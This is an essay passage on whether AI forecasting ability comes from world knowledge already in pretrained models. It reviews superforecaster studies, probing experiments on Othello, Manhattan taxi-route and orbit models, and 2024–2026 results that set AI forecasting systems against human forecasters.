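| Trained teams against superforecasters | 33% | 51% | 30% | 19% |
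| Untrained individuals against superforecasters | 47% | 50% | 32% | 17% |

For individuals, the course added no information, with an estimate of 0.34 both with and without it. Its designers meant it to reduce biases such as neglect of base rates, but it mainly made forecasts less erratic. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it helped people translate vague hunches into numbers, for example by noticing that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1. Starting from a base rate would also steady a forecast.

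This is close to what the elicitation view predicts. Teams did gain information, as expected when members send each other news articles. Retrieval likewise gives a language model new information.

Superforecasters had an information level of 0.60, against 0.32 for untrained individuals, so they knew or noticed much more that mattered. But this extra information explains only 17% of their advantage, because the untrained forecasters lost so much accuracy to noise.

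Noise can reflect gaps in understanding as well as unsteady judgement. In the model, a reaction to an irrelevant signal counts as noise, but knowing which signals are irrelevant can be part of understanding a subject. Somebody who understands a country's politics, for example, knows which of a minister's threats to ignore. A short course on probability can't have taught people much of this about dozens of countries, so this doesn't change the result for training. For the superforecasters, some of the reduction in noise may well come from better world models. Satopää and colleagues also class overconfidence as noise, so their categories don't exactly match calibration and resolution.

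### Where knowledge helped

IARPA deliberately chose the tournament's questions from scattered subjects, such as bond yields, Arctic sea ice and Ebola, to measure general forecasting ability with as little help as possible from specialised knowledge. The tournament was therefore not a neutral test of what knowledge is worth. The number of questions has a similar effect. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that tournaments need thirty or more questions to identify the best forecasters, and that few people can spend ten hours on each. Forecasters with less time will rely on general habits.

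Even so, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants in the same tournament, found that the political knowledge forecasters brought with them was one of the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation, but not at predicting changes to borders. Understanding a subject may matter more when forecasters can't find the answer in recent news.

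Yet someone can identify a real cause and still forecast hardly any better. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) argue that studies of civil war had found many statistically significant relationships but gave little accurate guidance on where wars would break out. They warned that theory was unlikely to advance much beyond national income per head and population unless researchers tested their models on data not used to build them.

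Part of the problem is overfitting, in which a model captures accidents of the data it was built on. But even a real cause may barely improve forecasts. Suppose ethnic exclusion doubles a country's yearly risk of civil war from 1% to 2%, and half of all countries practise it. Over 10,000 country-years, there would be about 100 wars with exclusion and 50 without, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. A forecaster who learns of the effect would stop forecasting 1.5% for every country and instead forecast 2% for those with exclusion and 1% for the rest. The expected Brier score would improve from 0.014775 to 0.01475, or by less than 0.2%.

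Most people would think it important to discover a factor that doubles the risk of war, but knowing about it would barely improve a forecaster's scores. So forecasters whose accuracy improves only slightly may still have learned something new about causes.

Ward and colleagues wanted to use prediction to test theories, and better data can make such tests more informative. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward 2013) describes a monthly model that accounts for each country's social and geographical context. The model forecast conflict up to six months ahead about as accurately as it reproduced conflict in the previous ten years.

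### Do the best forecasters reason about causes?

A defender of the learning view can reply that superforecasters do think about mechanisms. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyse forecasters' written reasons. Top forecasters scored higher on "dialectical complexity", which means weighing opposing considerations. Weighing these for a ceasefire or an election is hard without some idea of what motivates the people involved.

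The same forecasters also referred more often to comparison classes and to the past. Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster reasoned causally, from how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues would bet on the second forecaster in the long run, though they allow that insight into an unusual leader sometimes gives the better forecast.

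Mellers and colleagues describe a case in which relying on the base rate led to poor forecasts. In September 2011, forecasters were asked whether a deadly clash involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began near 20%, the usual frequency for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as time passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death on a fishing boat. Trained teams scored worse than untrained individuals, 1.44 against 1.31. A better theory of regional politics probably would not have helped much in predicting the stabbing.

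Written reasons are weak evidence about what produced a forecast, because people can choose a number first and explain it afterwards. A better test would be to ask forecasters what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a later programme intended to do this. Analysts rely on such judgements whenever they draw lessons from a failure, but researchers had rarely measured how accurate the judgements were.

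Nobody can rerun history, so FOCUS had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, including replayed games of Civilization, in which rival societies expand, trade and fight. The organisers can change one decision in a simulation and see what follows, so counterfactual questions have right answers. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that Tetlock, Mellers and some of the superforecasters entered, so the programme was well placed to test whether ordinary forecasting skill carries over to such questions.

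IARPA says FOCUS made analysts better at learning from the past but gives no figures. Tetlock's *Vita* (2025) lists no publication since 2017 with FOCUS or Civilization in its title. Neither source shows whether good forecasters were also good at counterfactuals. *ForecastBench-Sim* makes it possible to study that question in AI models.

### How far the human case applies to language models

In the strongest human result, people who already knew a lot about the world cut their errors by 7 to 12% after a course that taught them little or nothing more about it. A language model could therefore make a similar gain without new world knowledge. Language models are also noisy, as people are, and the same model can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Experiments on the AI forecaster AlphaBet similarly distinguish between gains from better evidence and gains from better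 probabilities.

But a 45-minute course is more like a paragraph of advice in a model's prompt than like training a model to forecast, which changes its weights. The elite teams were partly a product of selection, which is closer to picking the best of many models than to improving one. Human forecasters also get very little practice. Participants in the Good Judgment Project answered an average of 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, and typically waited about three months to learn the outcome. OpenForecaster trained on about 52,000 questions. Even if people learn few new patterns from a hundred outcomes, a model might learn some from five hundred times as many.

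## Models trained only to continue sequences: board games, taxi routes and orbits

Researchers have trained networks to continue sequences from domains with known rules, such as board games and the streets of Manhattan, then checked whether the networks had learned those rules. This makes it easier to judge what a network learns from millions of predictions than in a domain like Ukrainian politics, where nobody can write down the rules. These experiments test the premise of the elicitation view, that next-token prediction already builds world models.

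### A board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of squares, such as A4, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed every training game that began with one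 particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to read the board from the network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong 1.7% of the time about whether a square was black, white or empty, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this internal board by editing it. They paused the calculation partway, adjusted the activity until the probe read one square as black instead of white, and let the calculation finish. The predictions changed to match the edited board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even on boards that no legal game can reach.

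*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) made the board easier to read from the network's activity by labelling discs "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. With these labels, a probe that only takes weighted sums of that activity was right more than 99% of the time, according to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

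The network seems to work out the board using many local rules, whereas a person would apply one general rule. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if somebody has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied. In one layer, short rules about the board accurately described 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Disabling the neurons tied to one pattern of discs mostly damaged predictions of moves made legal by that pattern. A set of local rules still counts as a world model if it gives the right board, but it may have gaps for positions that few training games covered.

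### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Checking whether a model's next moves are legal can be a poor test of whether it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

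Three transformers were each trained on a different set of routes between Manhattan's intersections, with each route written as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set contained shortest routes, another contained near-shortest routes produced by varying the assumed street lengths, and the third contained random walks. All three models named a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

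Two further tests checked whether the models kept track of the taxi's location. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they reach different intersections and a continuation is legal at only one of them, the model should allow it only after the route that leads there. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones.

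| Training routes | Same place, same continuations (1 is perfect) | Different places told apart (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Near-shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors couldn't explain this, since adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate gave a much better map.

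But the random-walk model did contain a good map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could identify the taxi's position from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they edited that position, the model chose the correct turn for the new one in 93% of test cases. The model made mistakes because thousands of intersections share a limited number of internal dimensions, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can exceed it. This happens mostly when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, which was very rare in the training routes. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with only legal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. A model can therefore have an accurate world model and still use it unreliably, as proponents of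 the elicitation view suppose.

In the models trained on efficient routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position that accurately at only 12.7% of intersections for the shortest-route model and 17.1% for the near-shortest one. Both models had instead learned what they call a goal compass, an internal signal for the direction of the destination. On efficient trips, that signal and a rough estimate of location are enough to choose nearly every turn correctly.

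The random-walk model had far more training data, with 91 million routes against 2.9 million shortest ones. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because the near-shortest set had 31 million routes and its model was no better than the shortest-route model. Variety seems to matter more. A random walk also works like an experiment, because the taxi turns at random and what follows shows the effect of the turn. The data also cover parts of the map that a sensible driver would avoid. Richens and Everitt's theorem likewise requires an agent to cope with interventions throughout its environment.

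Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. A network trained on random games kept making legal moves after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The championship set was much smaller, with about 140,000 games, so the difference could be due to the variety of the data, the amount, or both. Still, political news resembles championship games more than random ones, because the people in it nearly always act for a reason.

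### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

A person who understands gravity can use it for problems other than predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the orbit study mentioned earlier, Vafa and colleagues tested whether trained models could similarly apply what they had learned to new problems. They examined inductive bias, which is how a learner chooses among the many rules that could fit a few examples. A learner that has learned a world model should prefer rules that make sense in that world.

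Their inductive bias probe works as follows, with Othello as the example:

1. Choose a world model to test for, and say when two inputs share a state. Two lists of moves share a state if they lead to the same board.
2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state. The researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, and take 100 labelled examples.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those examples, which means training it a little further, and record its answers for other lists of moves.
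4. Repeat this with 100 different random tasks, starting from the original model each time.
5. Compare the answers across tasks. Lists that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones.

A board that was not among the examples has no correct answer, so the probe measures only which inputs the model treats alike. In physics, states can be more or less similar, so the researchers compare the model with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The oracle's answers show how similar the answers for similar states should be.

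A transformer pretrained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining had not made the model rely more on the state of the board. The pretrained model was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, which its training never rewarded it for telling apart.

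This is compatible with the probes that read the board almost perfectly, because an ordinary probe shows that the information is present, while the inductive bias probe shows whether the model relies on it when it learns something new from a few examples. But pretraining helped a great deal when there were far more examples. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to identify which colour held more squares, and it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

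The orbit model was a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true ones. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet stayed still. But it did badly on the inductive bias probe, giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

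They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers next fine-tuned it on forces from thousands of solar systems. They took five samples of its predictions, which they call galaxies, and applied symbolic regression to each. Symbolic regression is an algorithm that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers.

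| Sample | Force law recovered from the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. They shouldn't be read as laws the network had learned, because symbolic regression always returns some formula. Strange formulas that change from sample to sample suggest that no stable law lay behind the predictions. The data were good enough to find one, since symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples from the predictions of an oracle that was given the true masses and positions and used the two most similar known cases.

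Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the data was encoded. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated tokens, so the network first had to learn which bins were neighbours, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added some noise during training.

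What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely. This is roughly Kepler's approach, since he described orbits as ellipses before anyone could explain them. With only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well, which is closer to Newton's approach. Liu and colleagues used a simplified world in which every sun has the same mass, so the force depends only on position and is easier to learn than in the original study.

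The networks that fitted ellipses predicted better than those that calculated the orbit one step at a time, because fitting a curve through many points evens out noise, whereas errors accumulate from step to step. So choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would mean choosing the one with the less accurate account of the force. But an ellipse can't show what would happen if the sun lost half its mass.

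### Whether large language models are different

The main reply is that these networks were small and were trained on only one kind of data. A network trained only on coordinates does not need the concept of force to predict them. A pretraining corpus contains orbits along with textbooks, engineering problems and accounts of failed rocket launches, and the most efficient way to predict all of these may be to learn the physics they share.

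Vafa and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, and the recovered laws were wrong. But all three models can state Newton's law when asked, so the test shows that they failed to apply knowledge they had. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since appeared.

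Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that simple probes could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical figures from the large language model Llama-2, and they described these representations as basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to appear near each other and involve no reasoning about the sentence.

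The averaged vectors of the words in a place's name explained 50 to 59% of the variation in coordinates. Using one vector for each Wikipedia article raised this to 79%, compared with about 90% for Llama-2 on the same places. Llama-2's median error was also much lower, at 758 km against 2,448 km. But much of its advantage came from putting places in the right country, which shared vocabulary can reveal, and it was much weaker at ordering places within a country. When Barenholtz trained the probe without one continent and tested it there, Llama-2 and the word vectors all did worse than guessing that continent's average coordinates for every place.

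Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically how word statistics can lead models to represent cyclical time as circles and maps as curved sheets. Sutskever could reasonably answer that word statistics have this structure because the world does. But a map that can be largely reproduced from simple word counts is still weak evidence that a model understands how places affect one another.

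The same caution applies to politics, because a model could contain information about which groups vote for which party but none about what would change their minds. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports that in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, left-wing, centrist and right-wing positions on globalisation and the economy lie roughly in that order along one internal direction, though the centre is less distinct. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites similar evidence and uses language models to reconstruct how people vote from their social backgrounds.

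Tracking changes is a harder test than placing things on a map. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters can track people and objects in stories better than human readers do. But in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models collect the relevant information only when they reach the question, rather than updating a picture of the situation after each event. The models handle the removal of an object with an internal tag that applies across the whole text and causes predictable mistakes. This method can give good answers without anything like Othello-GPT's board.

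Results are also mixed on how well models predict the effects of actions. *From Word to World* (2025), which covers the household experiment described earlier, also tested models in a simulated science laboratory. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 three examples raised its accuracy from 57% to 73%, and smaller models reached 98% after training on recorded interactions. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which pretrained models were poor at predicting what actions do in formal planning problems. It reports that fine-tuning on carefully chosen data partly corrects this.

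Training on varied text therefore seems to give large models much broader knowledge than a single-domain network has. Forecasters need to know both the state of the world and the rules by which it changes, but the evidence that models learn the first is stronger than the evidence that they learn the second.

### What a good score leaves open

These experiments weaken any argument that infers a world model from accurate prediction alone. The orbit model predicted almost perfectly and still gave nonsensical forces, so a low pretraining loss isn't enough to show that a model has learned a world model. The same problem applies to a low Brier score in forecasting training. Adjusting a base rate for recent headlines may predict political events the way an ellipse predicts a planet's orbit, which works well as long as nothing disturbs the system.

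The taxi models still give the learning view some support, because changing the training task improved the map. Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk models of the same size, one of which also had to predict its own next internal state. A probe correctly identified the intersection a turn leads to in 94.8% of cases for that model, against 81.9% for the other. So a new objective can add structure that next-token prediction alone leaves incomplete. However, that objective gave the network detailed feedback after every turn, which forecasting training does not provide.

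The most useful result for the elicitation view comes from economics. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) asked open language models for figures such as a county's unemployment rate or a company's total assets, and trained a simple linear model to estimate the same figures from the language models' internal activity. The linear model was more accurate than the written answers and needed only a few dozen labelled examples for training. The extra accuracy came from information that was already in the language models but missing from their answers.

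Forecasting training could work in much the same way, with tens of thousands of outcomes instead of a few dozen labels. Researchers could test this by training a linear model on the base model's internal activity, using the same questions and articles, and comparing the linear model's forecasts with those of the forecasting-trained model. If the two were equally accurate, forecasting training would probably have added little knowledge of the world.

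## General models that forecast as well as top humans without forecasting training

If pretraining already supplies most of the knowledge a forecaster needs, general models should become good at forecasting without being trained for it. The years from 2024 to 2026 were a natural experiment, because AI companies were improving their models mostly for other purposes, such as coding and mathematics, while tournaments scored the models' forecasts against people's. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

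### How the systems work

The leading systems put a general model inside a scaffold, software that calls the model many times, gives it tools such as web search, and combines its answers. The scaffold does not change the model's weights. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes the scaffold used by the forecasting company Mantic.

The system starts with research agents, which are models that search and read on their own. For the question "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", they look for a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements from President Trump and news about the Venezuelan economy. The system then summarises the findings and gives the summary to a general model such as Gemini 3 or GPT-5, which makes the prediction.

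The general model describes several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each a weight, and estimates how soon the event would happen in each. Suppose it gives 30% weight to a scenario where a military build-up is preparation for a strike, with a 60% chance of an attack before the deadline. It gives the other 70% to a scenario where the build-up is a bluff, with a 5% chance of an attack. The forecast is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 22%.

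Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, tried a similar product from FutureSearch. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040, because some philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections. The system took five minutes, cost him $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. All three forecasts could be wrong in the same way, so larger comparisons on questions with known outcomes are more informative.

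### The record from 2024 to 2026

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (July 2025) found that the best models still forecast less accurately than experts, though perhaps as accurately as the average user of a forecasting site.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the most direct comparison. A team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, answers the same questions as a team of the best bots, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. The head-to-head score is roughly 100 times the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to the true outcome. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores so far.

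| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could have been slightly better. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the spring, and four of ten did in the summer.

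The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest that both people and bots enter. In the Fall 2025 cup, Mantic's system came fourth, ahead of most professional forecasters and of the community prediction, which combines the forecasts of the site's users. According to Thinking Machines, the system used no fine-tuning. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 cup. On 20 August, a bot called laertes was leading the summer cup with 661 points to the best human's 621. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the cup for the first time.

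De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the cups to exhibition matches. Rankings in them also depend heavily on how many questions a forecaster answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own studies, describes a simple bot running Gemini 2.5 Pro that ranked 23rd of 539 entrants in the Fall 2025 cup. But only 42 of them answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot ranked 23rd in that group too.

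ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. About half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the rest from data series such as share prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.081, were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101.

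AI systems had probably closed the gap with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would appear 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove parity, but the institute notes that the 95% intervals overlap substantially and fit parity better than an AI lead.

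The superforecasters in this comparison last answered questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how much harder or easier today's questions are. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses a "frozen human baseline". The institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

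The other weakness is in the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement about unusual events. Forecasters see the current market price when they answer. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark reliably beat that price, after allowing for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system could therefore approach superforecasters on these questions by copying the market price, without knowing much itself.

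The Metaculus comparison with the Pros avoids the first problem because both teams answer the same questions in the same season, so it is the better evidence that AI has caught up.

### How much of this comes from general training

Metaculus also runs dozens of simple bots that differ mainly in the model they use. Each gets a news summary and nearly the same short prompt, with instructions to state the time remaining, the status quo, and one scenario for each outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that the best models improve by about 0.9 points a month in such tests, and that GPT-5.1 scores about 16 points higher than GPT-4o. The search tool seems to matter less. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring results*, eleven bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, and their scores were too close to tell apart.

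This is the strongest available evidence for the elicitation view. Models got better at forecasting as their developers improved them in general, while the instructions and the type of news stayed nearly the same. The gains may come from broader knowledge, better reasoning or both, but they didn't require rewarding the models for predicting events.

General models alone did not close the whole gap, though. Simple bots finished first and second in the tournaments of early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026, when scaffolded bots nearly matched the Pros. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold adds 5 to 11 points per question, about as much as nine months of progress in the models. The bot team gained about 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Scaffolds could account for a quarter to a half of that gain, although the earlier teams also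 included some scaffolded bots.

ForecastBench shows a similar gap. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports its scores on an index where perfect foresight earns 100 and answering 50% to every question earns 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general models without special tuning just over 61. The benchmark's standard test of a plain model doesn't give it any news.

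A scaffold gives the model better evidence and improves how the system turns the model's answers into a probability, but it can't teach the model anything lasting. Some of the improvement is simple calibration. Metaculus found that rescaling bots' probabilities with a curve fitted to past outcomes lowered their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't contain knowledge of politics. The scaffold's contribution therefore also supports the elicitation view, although it weakens the claim that general models are top forecasters on their own.

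Fresh news matters even more. In one live test that *AI forecasting in 2026* cites, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times as high. This shows that a model can't forecast this month's events well from memory. It doesn't show that the model lacks understanding, because any forecaster needs current facts.

De Neufville attributes the systems' success mainly to how much work they do. He thinks their judgement is generally worse than people's, because they lack the feel for events that comes from living. But they can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If he is right, AI could forecast as well as the best humans with a poorer world model.

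The most serious threat to the experiment is that the models may have been trained to forecast. Mantic says only that the models it used had not been, "to our knowledge". AI companies could easily include resolved forecasting questions in their reinforcement learning without announcing it. The ForecastBench results are especially uncertain for this reason, because the rules allow fine-tuning and xAI and Google DeepMind entered their own systems.

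Undisclosed forecasting training probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The best simple bots in spring 2026 used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, so several competing companies would have had to train for forecasting without saying so. Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised systems. Mantic later trained a model specifically to forecast, which allows a more direct test of what such training adds.

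### Models whose knowledge stops early

A cleaner experiment would train a model only on text written before a certain date, then test it on later events. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1914 could not have memorized the First World War. If it gave sensible probabilities for a war between the great powers, it must have learned something about the causes of such a war from the earlier text.

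Telling a current model to ignore what it knows is a poor substitute for using a model that doesn't know the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know what had happened. The same problem undermines several early claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because researchers tested the models on past events, and the models may have remembered the answers or found them in search results.

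The nearest evidence comes from ordinary models as their training data ages. Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions generated from the news, found that models' performance fell over four years by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Some of the decline may have occurred because the models had already read about the earliest events, which would have raised their early scores. The rest suggests that much of the knowledge that helps a model forecast, such as who holds office and which disputes are active, goes out of date. General knowledge of how elections or wars work should last longer. But these results can't show whether a model could anticipate a major break, such as a world war, from older text alone.

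### The failure on AI progress

AI itself has changed quickly, and forecasts of its progress have been much worse. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems that year. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In November, a proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

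Reliance on base rates is the most obvious explanation. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the list appeared, a rate of about 4% a year. That is close to the forecast, but it is little guide to what happens when AI systems start working on the problems. Metaculus also prompts its simple bots with a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". There are fewer similar past cases to draw on for AI systems with new abilities than for elections or ceasefires.

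Yet people who looked at the trend instead of the status quo also went wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, gave a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours. The previous trend pointed to somewhat less than 20, but she went higher in case progress was speeding up. Less than two months later, a new model reached about 12 hours, although the uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

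Knowledge of AI seems to have helped people predict its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. This resembles the earlier finding that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation, and suggests that general forecasting skill can't replace a good model of the field.

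Some experts told Alexander that there is nothing to explain. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty, so a single AI success in mathematics is little evidence of poor calibration. Even many misses may come from the single mistake of underestimating the speed of AI progress, because most forecasts about AI depend on that speed.

Other forecasts of AI have also been accurate or erred in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, but the forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own well-known scenario of rapid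 AI progress, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

These results show that not everybody underestimates AI. They don't fully excuse the superforecasters, who according to Alexander have underestimated it year after year. Superforecasters have more forecasting practice than almost anyone, so practice evidently doesn't correct this error. Forecasting training could even make a model underestimate AI more, if most of the training questions reward betting on the status quo.

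## Training on yes-or-no questions: what the gain consists of

Mantic's tournament system relied on general models from other companies. In a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, Jeen, Aitchison and Mantic reported training a model specifically for forecasting. Their experiment is the clearest so far on yes-or-no questions.

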